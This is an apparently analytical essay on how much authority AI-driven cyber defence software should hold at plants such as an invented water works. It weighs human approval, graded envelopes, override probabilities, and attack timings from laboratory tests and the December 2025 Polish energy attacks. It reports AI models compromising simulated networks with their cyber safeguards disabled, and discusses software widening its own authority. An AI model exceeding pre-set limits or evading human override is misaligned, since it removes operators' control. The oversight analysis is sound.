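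A fixed trip that starts on an AI alarm falls between these cases, but the agencies' warning is better read as covering it. Their caution extends to AI "directly influencing control", and a model whose alarm stops the dosing pump does that. They also warn that false alarms from AI could cause unnecessary downtime or safety incidents, and that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently. This kind of trip could go wrong in both ways. Its defenders can argue that the model controls nothing, because it produces only a yes or no and logic that engineers have tested does the rest. However, the agencies were worried about the inference that comes before that logic.

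The reading matters less if the model can't cause a trip by itself. In the October incident, the software also had to confirm that the new dose was outside the approved range and that nobody had booked maintenance. If engineers would accept a trip based on those two facts alone, also requiring the AI alarm can only make trips rarer. The model could then fail to stop an attack, but it couldn't shut down a plant that was receiving only permitted commands.

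### What the 2026 zero trust guidance leaves out

Zero trust is an approach to security in which nobody is trusted merely for being inside the network, and defenders assume that an intruder is already there. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), which the agency wrote with the FBI and the US departments of War, Energy and State, applies this approach to plants. It has no passage on software that responds to an attack by itself, though a guide that assumes an intruder is already inside might be expected to call for such software.

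The guide comes closest to authorising automatic response when it recommends that response plans define when and where to disconnect systems, but it gives that advance authorisation to people, the "pre-authorized personnel" named in the plan. It also tells operators to scope the blocking functions of security software carefully, because blocking can interfere with operators' work or with safety-critical processes. This advice only makes sense if software sometimes blocks things, so the guide's silence on automatic response isn't a ban.

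CISA and its partners say the decision to shut down should depend on which system the intruder has reached. If it is the safety network, stopping the plant early may limit the damage to financial loss. If it is an engineering workstation disconnected from everything else, the owner may choose to keep running. They warn that isolation can itself lead to a safety incident, and want security staff to work out with operators which functions can continue without their usual links, and for how long. They also call emergency access non-negotiable, meaning that staff must be able to bypass security controls when safety depends on it. An automatic lockout that left the supervisor unable to reach the pump would not meet this requirement.

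The guide also offers some support for automation. It calls for decision matrices and flow charts, reviewed at least quarterly and tested at least annually, and a tested flow chart is close to a program. Whether software can follow it depends on the questions it contains. Software is well suited to checking whether a dose is above the limit, but judging whether the process can tolerate being isolated on a given night may require someone who has been at the plant since that evening.

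### One person on shift

The case for human approval is weakest when approval requires a chain of phone calls, because each call gives an attacker more time. A company can avoid these calls by giving one person on each shift standing authority to act without asking anybody.

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory standards for the high-voltage grid. The current version of its *Transmission Operations* standard, TOP-001-6, requires each transmission operator to "act to maintain the reliability of its Transmission Operator Area", either directly or by instructing others. Generating companies and local distributors must obey those instructions unless doing so is physically impossible or would breach safety, equipment or legal requirements. The standard makes no exception for waiting for a manager's consent. IESO's *Standards/Directories Enforcement Dates*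 (2026) shows that this version took effect in Ontario in April 2024. Coyne's *Standards Update* (2026), a briefing from the grid's regional reliability body in Texas, lists no replacement among the standards due to take effect.

In this standard, though, a "transmission operator" is a company, not the person at the desk. The only power the standard gives individual control-room staff is to approve planned outages and maintenance of control, monitoring and communications equipment. Isolation may switch off similar equipment, but during an attack it is unplanned. The company must delegate the wider authority to the shift.

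California ISO coordinates the grid across the areas of several companies. Its single-page *Reliability Coordinator Authority* (2025) authorises operators on duty to order those companies to take any necessary action, up to cutting off customers, "without obtaining prior approval". The operators do not need to ask senior staff or management, including the manager of real-time operations.

The grid therefore relies on automatic relays to disconnect customers when the frequency collapses and there are only seconds to act, as in Great Britain in 2019, and on people when there is time to judge how much to cut and where. According to MRO's *Managing Periods of Bulk Power System Instability*, guidance from a regional reliability body, a company's own operators can always disconnect customers manually in a local emergency. Chemical plants similarly set the conditions for an emergency shutdown in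 advance but leave a person on site to decide whether they have been met. Under eCFR's *§ 68.69 Operating procedures*, a US rule on preventing chemical accidents, a plant's written procedures must state those conditions and assign responsibility for the shutdown to qualified operators.

Suppose an alarm sounds at a water works at 03:12, and the shift supervisor takes three minutes to read the screen and ask a colleague about the new chemical dose. If wrongly dosed water takes 20 minutes to reach the outlet valve, the supervisor has 17 minutes left to act (all times are illustrative). That is enough time to close the gateway, put the controller into local mode and restore the old dose from the panel. Any overdosed water still has to be held back or drained, but treatment may not have to stop for the night, whereas the automatic sequence would have gone straight to the safe state. Human judgement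 doesn't guarantee the milder choice, however. People, not software, ordered the shutdown of the Colonial fuel pipeline in 2021.

In one respect, a shift supervisor at the water works is less prepared to act alone than a grid operator. A grid operator mostly acts on measured voltages and flows, and has trained for years to interpret them. A supervisor who gets a cyber alarm has to judge whether a login is hostile, which is usually the security lead's skill. With standing authority, the supervisor doesn't have to wait for permission, but may still need to call someone for advice.

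It also gives an impostor a single person to deceive. When NERC was drafting an earlier version of its standard, the utility Central Lincoln objected to the duty to obey operating instructions. It complained that it would have to choose between cutting off customers on the word of a possible scammer and risking a violation (NERC, 2014). Without a way to validate instructions, it argued, the duty posed a greater risk to reliability than the one it addressed. The current version still makes no exception for doubt about the caller's identity. A water works that adopts the idea would need a way to verify a caller in less time than the attack takes.

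Human approval also requires someone to be on duty. Staffing one post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, which is more than four full-time jobs before holidays and sickness. Large grid operators already pay for such posts. A small water utility may have nobody on site at three in the morning, and standing authority is of little use to a supervisor who is asleep at home. During those hours, the utility must either let software act alone or delay its response until someone is awake to approve it.

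## The case for graded authority within fixed limits

A utility with nobody on site at three in the morning can give software partial authority. It could let the software record more network traffic at any time and close the vendor's gateway under agreed conditions, but require it to leave the supervisory server alone until a person is available. On this graded view, the amount of human approval an action needs depends on how much harm it would do if it were a mistake and how easily someone could undo it.

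Water regulators already grade authority for ordinary equipment. The Illinois Pollution Control Board's *Automatic Equipment*, a state rule on the design of water supplies, allows equipment to shut down a treatment process automatically if people restart it by hand. Groundwater plants whose treatment is closed to contamination may also start up automatically. The Wisconsin Administrative Code lists daily visits, standby operators for unattended plants, and a manual override for every treatment function. These rules fit the October sequence at the invented water works, in which software stops treatment and people restart it. They don't settle whether a suspicious login justifies stopping treatment.

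### Five properties of an action

In May 2026 the Australian Cyber Security Centre, CISA and four other agencies advised organisations to classify the actions of AI agents by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and to require human approval before any high-impact action. They said the people who design or run the system, not the agent, should decide where approval is necessary. Their guidance mainly concerns language-model agents in office IT, and they recommend limiting these agents to low-risk tasks for now.

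In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) turns the same idea into a rule with five criteria. The table applies them to stopping the dosing pump, using the illustrative times from earlier.

| Criterion | What it asks | Stopping the dosing pump |
|---|---|---|
| Consequence | How much harm does a mistake do? | Customers depend on 12 hours of stored water |
| Reversibility | How quickly can someone undo it? | Somebody has to drive in and restart treatment |
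| Time-criticality | Is there time for a competent person to review it? | Yes if the supervisor is on site and needs 3 of the 20 minutes, no if it takes 30 minutes to reach anyone |
| Verifiability | Can something independent of the software check the decision? | Yes for a dose outside the approved range, no for a suspicion about a login |
| Adversarial exposure | Can an attacker influence the evidence? | Yes, if it comes from the supervisory server |

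If there is no time for review, Ghanem's rule lets software act within limits that people set beforehand, as long as the action is easy to reverse or an independent check exists. If there is time, a person must approve any action that could do serious harm or is hard to undo. Software may advise but not act when no good check exists and either the possible harm or the exposure to attackers is high. The software may not take urgent actions that meet none of these conditions.

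The rule therefore gives the software different levels of authority over the same shutdown, depending on the reason for it. The software could stop the pump at night if a remote command exceeded the dose limit, because anyone can verify that from the records. If the reason were that a model found a login suspicious, it could only recommend stopping the pump. The software also has less authority when a supervisor is on shift.

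Ghanem calls reversibility the most important of the five, yet under the rule a good check can make up for a lack of reversibility. That may be too permissive for a plant. Ghanem says the framework covers software, and that physical systems need separate treatment because their actions often can't be undone.

### An envelope on the model of driverless cars

Regulators of driverless cars define an operational design domain, the conditions under which a car may drive itself, such as certain roads in certain weather. Kang, Yun and Choi (2026), in *SecODD*, adapt this to software that defends computer networks. Their operating envelope is a set of allowed combinations:

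envelope ⊆ assets × time windows × data sensitivity × actions

The right-hand side contains every combination of one entry from each of the four lists, and the envelope contains only the combinations the organisation has approved. Approving the entries in each list separately would be less precise, because a utility that approved "isolate" as an action and "Sunday night" as a time would not have specified which machines software may isolate on a Sunday night.

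Kang and colleagues give an example for a company's security operations centre:

| Dimension | Allowed | Not allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | Computers outside live operations, test accounts | Live administrator roles, services that customers use |
| Time windows | Supervised normal operation, approved quiet periods | Maintenance, migration, deployment, change freezes |
| Data sensitivity | Public and internal data, low-sensitivity records | Sensitive personal data, trade secrets |
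| Actions | Observe, alert, slow traffic, isolate one machine | Revoke credentials across the organisation, change policy across several customers' systems |

The example needs changes before it suits a plant. Its four dimensions include data sensitivity, which matters little to a dosing pump, but omit tank level, which matters a great deal. Tank level could be added through an additional rule from Kang and colleagues that lets observable circumstances temporarily widen the envelope. In their example, strong signs of ransomware and recent proof that the system's software is intact could temporarily permit the isolation of a live machine. A waterworks could similarly permit a pump stop only while its tanks are at least half full.

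The time windows are a bigger problem for small utilities. An unattended night is not "supervised normal operation", so unless the utility approved it as a quiet period, the software would lack authority under the company's envelope just when nobody else could act. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre is similarly cautious, and suggests running AI agents in office hours at first, then extending them to nights and weekends once the controls have proved effective. Formal guidance will replace this interim advice, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*.

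Within the envelope, Kang and colleagues' software is always in one of four control states:

- **Advisory:** the software proposes an action and a person decides.
- **Reversible automated:** the software acts, and staff can undo the action within a set time, for instance by releasing a quarantined computer within minutes.
- **High-impact automated:** the software takes a pre-authorised action with serious effects, and people must review it afterwards.
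- **Halt:** the defence software stops working and keeps only minimal authority.

The third state is less automatic than its name suggests. Elsewhere, Kang and colleagues require two people to approve high-impact actions that affect customer-facing equipment, and they judge that a hypothetical deployment fails because its software alerted people only after it had acted. Stopping the dosing pump affects every customer, so on a strict reading it would need two approvals on the night, which is more than many supporters of human approval ask for.

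Kang and colleagues call the move into their fourth state a "safe-state transition", which makes that state easy to confuse with a plant's safe state. The fourth state suspends the defending software and does nothing to the pump. A water works needs both kinds of stop, and they can interfere with each other. If someone halted the software after it had stopped the dosing pump but before it had shut the outlet valve, water without chlorine would flow into the tanks. The halt should therefore block new actions but let a trip already under way finish, preferably in logic separate from the defending software.

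### The chance that someone steps in

Kang and colleagues also propose to measure whether a person could really intervene in time. Their override probability is

*P*(*s*, *t*) = probability that a qualified person overrides the software before a deadline, given control state *s* and time *t*.

Records of how fast staff acknowledge alerts, whether the override channel works, and who is on call would provide an estimate of *P*. If the deadline is the end of the override window, *P* measures whether human supervision exists in practice.

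Suppose the water works holds 40 drills, and staff step in on time in all 20 daytime drills and in 14 of the 20 at night. The overall rate is 85 per cent, but the rate at night is only 70 per cent. Calculating the probability separately for day and night stops the good daytime results from hiding this. In Kang and colleagues' audit, oversight passes if 95 per cent of overrides arrive before the deadline. If unanswered calls count as failures, *P* must therefore be at least 0.95, and the water works would fail at night.

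A small utility would struggle to show that it passes. If its true probability of success in a drill were exactly 0.95, it would still succeed in 59 drills in a row about 5 per cent of the time, so it would need roughly that many without a failure to be reasonably confident that the probability is higher. At one drill a month, this would take almost five years. A large security centre that handles alerts all day could collect the evidence much sooner. Kang and colleagues had no field data, and they say that their thresholds are defaults for each operator to adjust.

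### A catalogue, a policy and a check

Kang and colleagues say little about how the software chooses among its permitted actions. *Adaptive Dynamic Security for Operational Technology Against AI-Powered Attacks* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes ADS-OT, a design for making that choice in industrial plants.

Like the KTH agent, the software estimates how far an attack has got and updates the estimate with each new observation. An odd login raises it slightly, and engineering software starting on a machine with no scheduled work raises it further. A policy learned in simulation then chooses a response. The training rewards the policy for reducing risk and penalises it for disruption, false alarms, needless changes and unsafe actions.

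The policy can choose only actions from a catalogue that people write before deployment. Each entry states which equipment the action affects, its benefit and side effects, who must approve it, how long it may last and how to undo it. Ghanem considers "Increase passive logging on the Cell 2 gateway for 30 minutes" specific enough, but not "block suspicious traffic", which doesn't specify which traffic to block, for how long or on whose authority.

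A separate check then examines each proposal. Write *b* for the software's current estimate, π(*b*) for the action that the policy proposes, and Σ for the check. The system carries out

- π(*b*), if Σ(π(*b*), *b*) = 1
- a fixed fallback, otherwise.

The fallback might be to change nothing, or only to monitor more closely. The check blocks actions such as active scanning of fragile controllers, unauthorised changes to a safety instrumented system, and anything that delays control traffic too much. Ghanem wants the check to be simpler and more conservative than the policy because it prevents unsafe actions, which a training penalty only discourages.

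The check is independent of the policy, but its formula uses the same estimate *b*, so a falsified tank level could cause errors in both unless the check has its own sensor. The fallback of changing nothing can also do harm, since it lets a real attack continue.

High-impact actions still need a person's approval, unless someone has authorised them in advance for a specific emergency. This exception permits the pump stop in the water works' March agreement, provided that the agreement describes the emergency narrowly.

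### What the simulation measured

Ghanem tested the design on a simulated factory with 120 employees and 74 pieces of equipment, including 12 controllers. The simulated attacker stole an engineer's credentials by phishing, entered remotely and tried to change a controller's program. Ghanem compared the learned policy with three alternatives across 1,000 such attacks: fixed controls, extra monitoring at the most exposed points, and rules that reacted whenever a signal crossed a threshold.

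| Strategy | Attacks that reached the process | Average time to containment | False alarms per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static controls | 24.7% | 310 minutes | 9 |
| Risk-based controls | 13.1% | 220 minutes | 13 |
| Threshold rules | 7.1% | 145 minutes | 22 |
| Learned policy | 3.3% | 90 minutes | 11 |

The learned policy did better than the threshold rules with half as many false alarms. But more than half of the total improvement came from the risk-based controls, which added monitoring but didn't adapt during an attack. A utility could make that improvement first without giving software any new authority.

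The experiment also didn't compare different degrees of authority. All four strategies had to follow the same safety limits, including approval before blocking critical traffic. The results therefore favour one way of choosing among permitted actions, but they don't show whether graded authority works better than a pre-authorised shutdown or human approval for every action.

The 90 minutes are counted from the attacker's first move, which may come long before any command reaches a controller, so the response may still be fast enough for the water works. But the result shows that this kind of defence works by making an attacker's progress harder over an hour or more, so it can't replace a trip that acts in seconds. The simulation also assumed reliable monitoring data and a policy trained on representative attacks. Ghanem, who co-founded the company CyDRA, says the next step is validation in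 live test facilities, and at less mature sites would use the system only for advice.

### Does the independent check help?

*BALLAST* (Mogollon-Gutierrez, Homaei and colleagues, 2026) offers more direct evidence about the check, from a water treatment testbed called SWaT. It studies a defence that keeps changing network addresses so that an intruder can't map the plant. The changes can delay or lose commands to the equipment. In 50 randomised runs, a version that changed addresses every minute pushed the water's pH outside its limits 16 times, and a learned version did so 5 times. This never happened without a defence, so the defences caused the excursions.

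Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues' own version forecasts how each change would affect the process and rejects any that would take it outside the safe range. The process never left that range. An intruder's probes found a live address slightly more often, 14.8 per cent of the time compared with 12.4 per cent for the learned version without the check.

The check may not account for all of the improvement, because the new version also let messages in transit finish before it dropped an old address. Fifty runs without a failure are also compatible with a true failure rate of up to 5.8 per cent per run. The forecast comes from a learned model, although a calculation of the water entering and leaving each tank backs it up. Ghanem prefers a check that is simpler than the policy, which would be hard to achieve with such a model but easier with a rule against stopping the pump when the tanks are below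 half full, since that rule needs no forecast.

### Grading the actions at the water works

As an illustration, the table sorts the possible responses at the water works into Kang and colleagues' four control states. Another plant could reasonably grade the responses differently.

| Action | On an ordinary night | Main reason | During booked vendor maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra logging at the gateway | Reversible automated | It doesn't touch the process | Unchanged |
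| Blocking vendor access | Reversible automated | Staff can reopen the gateway in minutes, and dosing continues | Advisory |
| Isolating the supervisory server | Advisory | Operators would lose readings and alarms while the pump kept dosing | Advisory |
| Stopping dosing and shutting the outlet valve | High-impact automated, only after an out-of-range remote command and with the tanks at least half full | Wrongly dosed water reaches the valve in 20 minutes | Advisory, with someone at the pump's panel |
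| Suspending the defence software | Halt | The plant continues under its ordinary controls | Unchanged |

Software is allowed to stop the pump but not to isolate the server. The pump stop can't always wait, its trigger is one that anyone can check, and it leaves the plant in a state that staff have rehearsed. Isolating the server is usually less urgent, because switching the controllers to local mode already stops them from obeying it. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem would let software isolate a live machine only if staff had tested its automatic restoration. After such a test, the water works could move server isolation up a grade if operators had another way to see the chlorine readings.

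Software should have less authority during maintenance, because legitimate work can look like an attack. Suppose the vendor books Tuesday from 22:00 to 02:00 to update the dosing controller. At 23:40 the engineer logs in from a hotel and triples the dose to test the pump, with the outlet valve shut. The same login and command would trigger the full sequence on another night, but closing the gateway during the update might leave the controller with only part of its program. The software should therefore show the supervisor what it would do and wait. The March agreement lets software close the gateway at any hour, so it would need an exception for maintenance.

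An intruder who knows the schedule could attack during the same four hours. The water works can reduce this risk by having someone at the panel throughout, so that approval takes a minute instead of half an hour. The exception should also end when the work does, rather than at the booked time. If the engineer finishes at midnight, keeping the exception until 02:00 weakens the defence for two hours with no benefit, and if the job overruns, the software might cut the engineer off at 02:00.

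Kang and colleagues also return the software to the advisory state when information about planned changes is missing or out of date. This protects maintenance work that someone forgot to book, if the software can tell the record is stale. But it also gives an intruder a reason to disable the booking system. A fixed dose limit inside the controller would keep working in either case.

Time limits need similar care. For power grids, *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* (Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani, 2026) proposes that automatic actions expire unless a person renews them. Its limits would allow software to isolate part of a network, but not to alter the logic of protective relays without emergency authority. Control would return to people when an action lasted too long, affected neighbouring networks too much or was taken with too little confidence. Expiry suits a block on a single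 login, but if the pump stop expired at dawn, treatment would restart by itself, which the Illinois rule forbids for most plants. At the water works, the software's permission to take further action could expire instead, while the pump stayed off.

### Starting with little authority

Several proposals would give software little authority at first and more as it proves reliable. In *Self-Healing by design*, Finner, Kumarswamy-Das and Gijsen (2026), of the Dutch research organisation TNO, describe three levels of authority for software in ships, aircraft and other complex systems. At the low level, the software mainly keeps logs. At the medium level, it makes limited changes on its own and asks a person to approve others. At the high level, it makes high-stakes decisions alone. They would match the level to the risk the owner accepts and raise it over time.

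Ghanem's staged plan for ADS-OT is more cautious. At first, the software only gives advice, and operators record which recommendations they accept. It may then automate passive, reversible measures such as extra logging. A good record at this stage is weak evidence for letting it control the pump, since years of harmless logging don't test its shutdown decisions. The operators' records are more useful because they cover every recommendation, but real attacks are rare, so the records mostly show how the software behaves when nothing is wrong.

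Finner and colleagues also want software to hold back a response at critical moments. Their example is a radar that the crew needs to keep running even though an intruder has probably compromised it. Similarly, stopping a pump at the water works during a large fire could leave the fire service short of water. In their demonstration program, a countdown can warn the user before a component restarts, and the user can bring the restart forward or postpone it. This would suit the water works if the software had 20 minutes to act and somebody was awake to see the countdown.

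### Who writes and tests the limits

In both of Ghanem's papers and in Kang and colleagues' framework, the organisation that runs the defence sets its limits. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem requires an accountable owner, independent of the team that builds or operates the models, to decide any change to the envelope. Software may not widen its own authority, and the records must name the person who approves each change. At the water works, the vendor could therefore not set the envelope, even though it knows the controllers best. The plant manager and security lead would need the vendor's advice, but someone without a stake in the product should have the final say.

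Writing down the limits forces people to settle disagreements they could otherwise leave unstated. Ghanem notes that security staff, engineers and operations managers weigh risk and downtime differently, so they must negotiate the learned policy's goals. A security lead may want the gateway to close at the first odd login, while a plant manager who has seen the vendor locked out may want it to stay open.

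Old limits can also be dangerous. The Australian centre and its partners warn that an outdated list of permissions may give an agent access that nobody intended. CISA's quarterly reviews and annual tests of response plans are a reasonable minimum. The water works should also revise the limits after any change of equipment, vendor or staffing. It should let the software read conditions that change daily, such as tank levels, directly from the plant.

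Kang and colleagues ask operators to publish a schedule for rehearsing overrides and reversals, but don't say how often rehearsals should take place. Under their proposal, if a rehearsal fails or recovery takes too long, the software loses its authority to act until staff have repeated the test successfully. This gives the manager a practical reason to fix a faulty override quickly, but it may also tempt staff to make the rehearsals easy.

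### Attacks and circumstances that nobody foresaw

In *earned autonomy*, a paper from the security company NullRabbit Labs, Morley (2026) objects that approving classes of action in advance works only against known threats. An attacker has every reason to try something the plant manager didn't foresee when approving those actions.

The objection is weaker than it looks, because an envelope lists permitted responses rather than attacks. Closing the gateway stops any intruder coming through it, even one using a new method. ADS-OT can also combine weak signals in ways that no one wrote as a rule. Neither capability helps when the envelope contains no effective response. If an attacker hid malicious code in a controller update that the vendor delivered by hand, closing the gateway would do nothing, and the software might have no permitted action that helped. It would then have to call someone,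 leaving the plant in the same position as under human approval, provided that its staff still knew how to respond without the software.

Kang and colleagues' rule for temporarily widening the envelope helps only a little, because someone must also write its conditions in advance. Broader conditions would cover more unforeseen situations but would give the software more power based on evidence an intruder might fake.

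An allowed action taken in circumstances that nobody foresaw may do more damage. Kang and colleagues work through two such failures, neither involving an attacker. In one, a server renames files in bulk during an approved migration, and the software mistakes this for ransomware and isolates the server. In the other, maintenance upsets a clock, valid login codes start to fail, and the software locks out accounts across the organisation. Kang and colleagues propose requiring two independent signs of ransomware before the software isolates a server. They would also no longer let it carry out mass lockouts, and would have it take milder steps instead, such as slowing down login attempts.

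## Whether attacks outrun human approval

The three views differ most over how much time an attack leaves. Human approval is fast enough only if detection, decision and action together take less time than the attacker needs to do harm. With the clock starting when the intruder gets in, the test is

*D* + *A* + *X* < *H*

where *D* is the time until an alarm sounds, *A* is the time from the alarm to a decision, *X* is the time it takes to carry the decision out, and *H* is the time until harm.

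An automatic response cuts *A* to almost nothing and leaves the other three alone. It therefore changes the outcome only when

*D* + *X* < *H* ≤ *D* + *A* + *X*.

Letting software act without human approval prevents additional harm only if the harm would occur after the software can respond but before a person could approve the response. The attacker's speed alone is not enough to show whether this is the case, because an alarm can come too late for either software or a person to prevent the harm.

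The test also needs a definition of harm. At the invented water works, harm means wrongly dosed water getting past the outlet valve. An intruder who takes over the office email also does damage, but stopping the pump would not reduce that damage.

### One attack, three ways to approve a response

Suppose that in an attack on the water works, the alarm sounds at minute 5 and the harm occurs at minute 16. The response takes a minute to carry out, whether a person or a machine triggers it.

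Software authorised in advance to act finishes at minute 6. A shift supervisor who may act without approval spends seven minutes reading the screen, checking with a colleague and ringing the security lead for advice, and finishes at minute 13. A committee of the security lead, the plant manager and an incident commander takes 44 minutes to assemble and agree, and finishes at minute 50. The table then varies the times of the alarm and the harm, and all its figures are illustrative.

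| Harm | Alarm | Automatic stop ends | Supervisor's stop ends | Committee's stop ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minute 16 | Minute 5 | Minute 6 | Minute 13 | Minute 50, too late |
| Minute 16 | Minute 20 | Minute 21, too late | Minute 28, too late | Minute 65, too late |
| Minute 36 | Minute 20 | Minute 21 | Minute 28 | Minute 65, too late |
| Day 3 | Minute 20 | Minute 21 | Minute 28 | Minute 65 |

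In the first row, the committee is too slow, but human approval still works because the supervisor has three minutes to spare. That margin disappears if the supervisor is at the far end of the site, and at a plant with nobody on duty, only the software can respond in time.

In the second row, the alarm comes after the harm, so it makes no difference who approves the response. A utility in this position would gain more from better monitoring than from giving software more authority.

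The third row adds the 20 minutes that wrongly dosed water takes to travel from the pump to the outlet valve. If the intruder sends the bad command at minute 16, the harm comes at minute 36, and the supervisor is again in time despite the late alarm. Many processes have some such delay because tanks fill and furnaces cool slowly, but there is none when a circuit breaker opens on an intruder's command.

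When the harm takes days, as in the last row, even the committee finishes with most of the time unused.

### Attack speed in the laboratory

The most direct comparison of attack and approval times comes from *Reimagining Cyber for a Faster Fight* (Medairy and Turner, 2026), an article in the company magazine of Booz Allen Hamilton, a US consulting firm and government contractor. It reports that a conventional security team took 45 minutes to get from the first alert to an incident commander's approval, while the AI attacker took full control of the office network in six minutes.

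Approval clearly came too late. Even if the alert had sounded the moment the attacker got in, the commander would have been 39 minutes late, and the 45 minutes do not include the time needed to carry out the decision. But an automatic response would also have had to detect the attack and finish within six minutes. This case also has the same limitation as Bagley's figure of 27 seconds, since an intruder who controls the office network may still be far from controlling a pump.

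The comparison gives one figure for each side, without the number of runs or a range, so it's hard to know how typical either is. Medairy and Turner also don't divide the 45 minutes into stages. The research was for Vellox Striker, a Booz Allen product that simulates AI attackers. In September 2026, the company announced its tests of 18 AI models and a new product for defending against such attacks in the same press release (Booz Allen, 2026). Booz Allen's *Cyber-Physical Defense Operations* also advertises the company's managed security monitoring. The company gains when customers believe that human defenders are too slow, though none of this makes the figures wrong.

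Booz Allen has also tested AI models on industrial equipment in its isolated OT laboratory. Townsend (2026) reports in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* that the models met every objective in eight scenarios, adapted when something blocked them, and moved physical equipment. They got from a compromised perimeter to the control network in just over 16 minutes.

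This result fits the water works better than the six-minute figure does. It weakens the common reassurance that an attacker who moves quickly through an office network will be slow among unfamiliar controllers. The 16 minutes end when the attacker reaches the control network, so the first row of the table is pessimistic in treating minute 16 as the moment of harm. They start once the perimeter has been breached, which is about when an alarm on the vendor's gateway might sound at the water works. The supervisor would then have nearly all of the 16 minutes.

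Attacks took much longer in a government test on a harder target. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes tests of OpenAI models on Zero Energy, the institute's hardest simulated network, in which it had not deliberately planted any way to break in. Two models compromised the network in every completed run without human help, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, and its quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

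On that run, a 45-minute approval would have been in time if an alarm had sounded within the first four and a half hours. No security team was watching, so the test can't show whether an alarm would have sounded. A real team might have cut the model off early, or the model might have worked more slowly to avoid notice. Thesis9 also points out that a setup error gave the model a head start and that the institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, so the result doesn't show what a member of the public could do with the model.

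The quickest run on Zero Energy took more than 50 times as long as Booz Allen's attack on an office network. The tests used different models and end points, so they can't show how much of the gap is due to stronger security. But they show that an attack at "machine speed" can take anything from minutes to most of a working day. The gap may also narrow. In April 2026 the institute reported the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended network, and by December two models had beaten a hardened one. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that, after the December result, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) told organisations to reassess their resilience now.

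Figures from real break-ins fall between the laboratory results. Medairy and Turner cite the security company ReliaQuest, which found that intruders took 34 minutes to move from the first machine to others, and four minutes in the fastest case. They also cite Palo Alto Networks, which found that the fastest quarter of intrusions led to data theft in 1.2 hours, down from 4.8 a year earlier. An approval that took 45 minutes would come before a theft at 1.2 hours only if the alarm sounded within the first 27 minutes. None of these figures measures the time to a physical effect.

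### The Polish attacks of December 2025

The fullest public record of physical effects comes from Poland. On 29 December 2025, during snow and low temperatures, attackers struck at least 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturer and two combined heat and power plants. CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team, published two reports on the attacks.

The larger heat plant supplies almost half a million customers. CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report* describes how the intruder launched a program there to destroy data across the company's computers. Security software on those computers detected the program changing files that served as tripwires, and blocked it without waiting for a person. By then the program had started on more than 100 machines. The intruder tried again the same day with a slightly different version, which also failed.

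No supervisor or committee could have matched that speed. This is good evidence for a narrow kind of automatic response. The software stopped a malicious program on office-type computers and did not act on a boiler or a turbine, so a mistaken block would have done little harm. CERT Polska also describes a separate attempt to overwrite disks on the company's servers, and doesn't credit the software with stopping it.

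The plant also had far more than a few seconds to respond. CERT Polska found signs of intrusion dating back to March 2025, and the same security software had detected a likely theft of passwords months before the final attack. CERT Polska couldn't fully confirm that the earlier and later intruders were the same. If they were, people had most of a year to deal with the intrusion before the automatic block saved the company.

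The smaller plant supplies heat to about 50,000 residents, and here the intruder did reach the machinery. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* gives these approximate times:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 to 25 December | The intruder explores the plant's network, with a broad scan on 21 December |
| 29 December, 5:30 | The intruder becomes active again |
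| 7:00 | The attack on the control systems stops a steam turbine and the water treatment for the process |
| 7:30 | Staff begin recovery |
| 10:10 | The intruder's activity ends |

The intruder attacked the turbine ninety minutes after returning, which was twice the time Booz Allen's commander needed. If an alarm had sounded at 5:30 and somebody had taken it seriously, even a slow committee could have cut the connection in time, and an alarm on the scan would have given the committee eight days to act.

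The staff didn't know that they were under attack. Contractors were doing maintenance, and the company first blamed the stoppage on an error by their engineers. It reported the event only for information, and CERT Polska opened an investigation because it knew of the other attacks that day. The staff nevertheless restored the controllers from stored copies of their programs while the intruder was still in the network, and customers lost neither heat nor electricity. The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months* reports that the staff began recovery roughly two hours after the sabotage, apparently measured from the intruder's return at 5:30.

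Automatic response might not have done much better that morning. Under the limits described earlier for the water works, scheduled maintenance would have restricted the software to giving advice. A trip at 7:00 would also have stopped the turbine, just as the intruder did. The useful action was to isolate the plant before 7:00, which required an alarm more than a faster decision.

The attacks on the wind and solar farms followed a similar course. CERT Polska believes the intruder at least partly automated the damage to equipment, so nobody could have approved a response to each step. But at some sites the preparation had begun days or weeks earlier. The farms lost contact with the grid operators but kept generating electricity, and CERT Polska judged that losing the output of all 30 would not have destabilised the Polish grid.

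In all these cases the attackers prepared slowly and then did the damage quickly. There is time for nearly any form of approval if the alarm comes during the preparation, but if it comes with the first destructive command, there may be time only for software to respond, or no time to respond at all.

However, the intruder may not have needed all of the preparation time. All the attacks fell on the same day, so the intruder may have been ready early and waited. An attacker can also choose a date when few staff are at work, and this one was exploring the smaller heat plant's controllers on Christmas Day.

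### What the 2026 incidents add

Akshay Joshi, who directs the World Economic Forum's cybersecurity centre, argues in *Why the old approach to cyberattacks no longer works* (2026) that attackers increasingly gain hidden access to infrastructure and hold it in reserve for a crisis. He wants defenders to find that access before anyone uses it, and governments and companies to agree before a crisis begins on who has the authority to make which decisions.

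In the timing test, hidden access can make *H* very long if defenders look for it, but very short if their first alarm is the attack itself. A plant could therefore need both a slow search, in which people can approve every step, and a fast response to any intruder the search misses.

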